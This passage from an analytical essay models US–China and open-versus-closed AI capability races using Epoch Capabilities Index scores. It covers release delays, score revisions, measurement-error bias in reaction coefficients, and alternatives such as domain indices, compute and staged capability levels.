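|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 15 July 2026 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
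| China and the United States | 16 July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| China and the United States | 1 September 2026 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Open and closed models | Average since January, as of May 2026 | 8 | 4 |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 11 | 6 to 7 |

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with an ECI of 157.3, on 16 July. It replaced Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max as the best Chinese model and cut the lag by almost three months. By September the lag had grown by a month and a half, only because time had passed; the gap in points hadn't changed. All three lags are within the range Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, when Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, and by 7 on average. The American record has since risen by more than 11 points, so calculating the lag for December would require an equally recent score for the best Chinese model.

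The lag is also uncertain because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On its release day, it would have been 7.1 months behind at the low end of that interval and 2.8 months behind at the high end. This range is rough because it treats the American scores as exact.

The estimates of how far open models lag don't form a single trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. It then lists seven months in a test of furniture assembly in September and six to seven in cybersecurity in October, but these cover particular abilities, so they don't show that open models have fallen further behind in general. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the British government's AI institute put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months,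 which roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI's average gaps for May, 8 points and four months, don't convert into each other, because leaders gaining 14 points a year need almost seven months to gain 8 points. One reason for the mismatch may be the rule for deciding when two models match. Under the strict rule used above, Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in those data, was five months behind on the day of its release.

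The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied the strict rule to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind at release. Under the same rule, it was 6.9 months behind on the ECI.

### Releases, secrets and revisions

A developer's public score stays flat for months and then jumps. Google's best score rose by about 2.5 points between February and early September 2026, then by 9 points within six weeks when Gemini 4 Argon arrived. Monthly differences would suggest that Google hardly improved and then improved very quickly. The joint fit instead lets x(t) rise smoothly between releases and treats each new model as one measurement of x(t).

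The strongest models may not be public. Epoch AI's data include Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, marked "Unreleased", but give it no ECI value. Even for released models, the release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025. That gap is as long as the average lag of open models in May. *Gemini 4 Argon* reached selected partners two weeks before the public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for safety testing, so the model existed before anyone could download it.

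If each side waits a fixed time before releasing a model, the effect on the lag is simple:

public lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

If the leader and the follower wait equally long before releasing their models, the public lag between them equals the true lag. But if the leader waits four months and the follower one, a public lag of six months means a true lag of nine. The modeller can't estimate these delays from public scores and needs other evidence, such as companies' accounts of when they began using a model internally.

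Epoch AI's revisions of old scores can change which model held the record. In the August data, GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5, by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September data, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, so it now counted as having set a record. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 at launch to 169 by October.

Lags can change even more. In the May data, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 had an ECI of 149.9, just below GPT-5's 150.0, so it was eight months behind on its release day in April. By September, Epoch AI had revised its score to 150.9. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro fell short of that score, so the first American model to match it was Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag was 4.6 months. A revision of less than one point had shortened the lag by more than three months because the best American score had barely moved between August and November 2025. Averaging over several of the follower's models reduces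 this problem. So does measuring against a trend line through the leader's scores, where the same revision changes the lag by less than a month, but using a straight trend line again assumes a scale.

### Reacting to a rival one can't see clearly

A government or company reacts to what it believes about its rival. Suppose that, in the catch-up race, the follower knows its own level but sees the leader's only after a delay of τ years. The catch-up term becomes 0.5(C_L(t − τ) − C_F(t)). Since the leader gains 15 points a year, its visible level is 15τ points below its true one, and the gap settles at

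G = 10 + 15τ

If the leader delays each release by four months, the true gap is 15 points instead of 10, and the lag is twelve months instead of eight. If the follower releases its models immediately, public scores still show a gap of 10 points. Secrecy thus lengthens the leader's true lead by exactly the time the leader withholds each model.

Delay can also destabilize a race, but it matters what arrives late. Faria and Martynyuk delay each side's response to its own level as well as to its rival's, and their limit for a stable race is only a third of the one an earlier researcher, Hill, had calculated. If each side reacts to its own level immediately and only the news about its rival is late, the roots λ satisfy

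(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl·e^(−2λτ)

If a disturbance doesn't die out, λ has a real part of zero or more. The left-hand side is then at least ab in size and the right-hand side at most kl, so no such root exists if ab exceeds kl. Late intelligence alone therefore can't make a stable race unstable, but slow restraint can, for instance when a company can't cancel data centres it has already ordered.

A follower's beliefs about the gap can be wrong as well as out of date. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Chinese models had reached near parity with American ones, citing Stanford's figure of a 2.7% gap. On the ECI, the best Chinese model was then about 8 points and almost five months behind. If a follower perceives only half the true gap, the catch-up term shrinks from 0.5G to 0.25G, and the gap settles at 20 points. Someone who fits the model to true capabilities will estimate a reaction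 coefficient of 0.25, and can't tell whether the follower reacts weakly or underestimates the gap.

Rivals may disagree about who is ahead. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the ECI, and after the method changed, Stewart put the probability that Astra was the more capable at 99%. That figure accounts for random error within the ECI but not for the choice of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed Astra 5 points below Fable 5.1 on its own index. OpenAI's managers would have seen themselves as defending a lead or catching up, depending on which index they followed. A modeller should therefore find out which measures each side follows, try several of them as the perceived level, and check whether the reaction coefficient keeps its sign.

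### How errors bias the reaction coefficient

A common way to estimate the reaction is to regress the follower's yearly gain on the gap at the start of the year. Let κ be the true slope, meaning how many extra points the follower gains in a year for each point of gap. The capability estimates contain errors, with variance s_L² for the leader and s_F² for the follower, and the true gap varies from year to year with variance V. If all the errors are independent, the regression gives on average

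estimated slope = (κV + s_F²)/(V + s_L² + s_F²)

The errors in the denominator pull the slope towards zero because they make the measured gap a poorer guide to the true one. The extra term in the numerator has the opposite effect. If the follower's score is too low by chance one year, the gap looks too large. The next score will probably be nearer the truth, so the follower will seem to have made an unusually large gain in response to the gap.

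The table assumes errors with a standard deviation of 2 points for both sides and a true gap that varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. The error size is realistic, since Claude Fable 5's 90% interval in September implied roughly the same value.

| True slope | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.66 |

The middle row corresponds to the catch-up race, in which a continuous rate of 0.5 per year closes 0.39 of the gap over a full year. A follower that ignores its rival seems to close about a quarter of the gap every year, and a follower that reacts strongly seems to react less than it does. The false reaction grows as the intervals get shorter. If both companies release a new model every quarter, with new errors each time, the follower that ignores its rival appears to close the gap at a rate of 0.94 per year.

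In Richardson's original form, which has separate terms for the two levels, errors in the rival's score usually make the estimate of k too small, while errors in a side's own score make the estimate of the drag a too large. Both biases make a race look more stable than it is.

Fitting the race equation within each of Epoch AI's draws and averaging the results is simpler than a joint fit and shows how much the estimates vary, but it increases the bias, because each draw adds random variation to an estimate that already contains an error. In the first row of the table, the false slope would rise from 0.24 to about 0.32. The joint fit avoids this because it treats the low score and the later recovery as two readings of one hidden path.

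The calculation leaves out how each side responds to the other within the period. If the leader also speeds up because the follower is catching up, each side's level depends on the other's, and an ordinary regression mixes the two reactions. Smith lists this among the standard difficulties in estimating arms races. Better capability scores don't remove it, so the modeller needs events that affect only one side, such as a chip shortage in one country.

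### When a general index is the wrong variable

A lead on the ECI need not be a lead in military or economic power. In Hong's test of office work, even the top two models on the index fell short of the standard for an employee. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the index, 11 points below the leaders, but in a controlled test by Epoch AI it still built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. It failed against Chrome. An attacker with GLM-5.3 only has to be good enough to beat the target's defences, even if the leader is better. A mathematical model of this threat should therefore use the attacker's level relative to the defences rather than the gap between two AI developers.

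A separate index for each domain measures what the actors care about more closely than a general index does. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. A company with Fable's scores that sells programming tools would consider itself behind Astra on the general index but ahead in the domain that matters to its business. Domain indices rest on less data, however. For most domain scores, Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks on which a model scores between 5 and 95%. Using two domains also doubles the number of state variables, and each side's progress in one domain may depend on its rival's progress in the other.

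Computing power is the most practical alternative. It has a true zero, it can be added up across companies, and governments can restrict it. The race equations would then describe how each side builds up computing power in response to the other, and the ECI would be an output. Stewart reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

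Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls it puzzling that American companies have far more resources but can't pull away in capability. The logarithm explains much of this. Ho and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 7 to 11 ECI points, so a sevenfold advantage would add only 6 to 9 points, not far above the gap of 5.2 points in July. The comparison is loose, since a country's total computing power is not what one company uses to train one model.

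Computing power also misses much of what drives capability. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grew at that pace, the same estimates would give 3 to 4 of the 14 ECI points that the leaders gain each year. Better methods would have to supply most of the rest, and they have no natural unit. Z.ai, for example, turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 by further training alone. Spending has the same weakness and also includes salaries, energy prices and waste. Computing power is itself hard to measure in a single unit. The speed at which chips run finished models can improve much more than their raw calculating speed, so Epoch AI has built a separate index for it.

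A modeller can also replace the continuous number with ordered stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement against levels named "High" and "Critical". The equations in a staged race model specify a developer's chance of moving up in a given month. A developer might have a 5% chance per month of reaching the next stage if it is tied with its rival and a 10% chance if it is behind, for average waits of 20 and 10 months. These coefficients have a real unit, probability per month, and the modeller doesn't have to decide whether the step from "High" to "Critical" is larger than the step before it.

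Stages suit questions about thresholds, such as whether a rival's breakthrough brings forward the date at which a second developer can automate its research. They show gradual change poorly and waste data, because progress within a stage isn't counted. The relative error in an estimated transition rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of transitions observed. Four transitions therefore give an error of about 50%, and reducing it to 10% would take a hundred.
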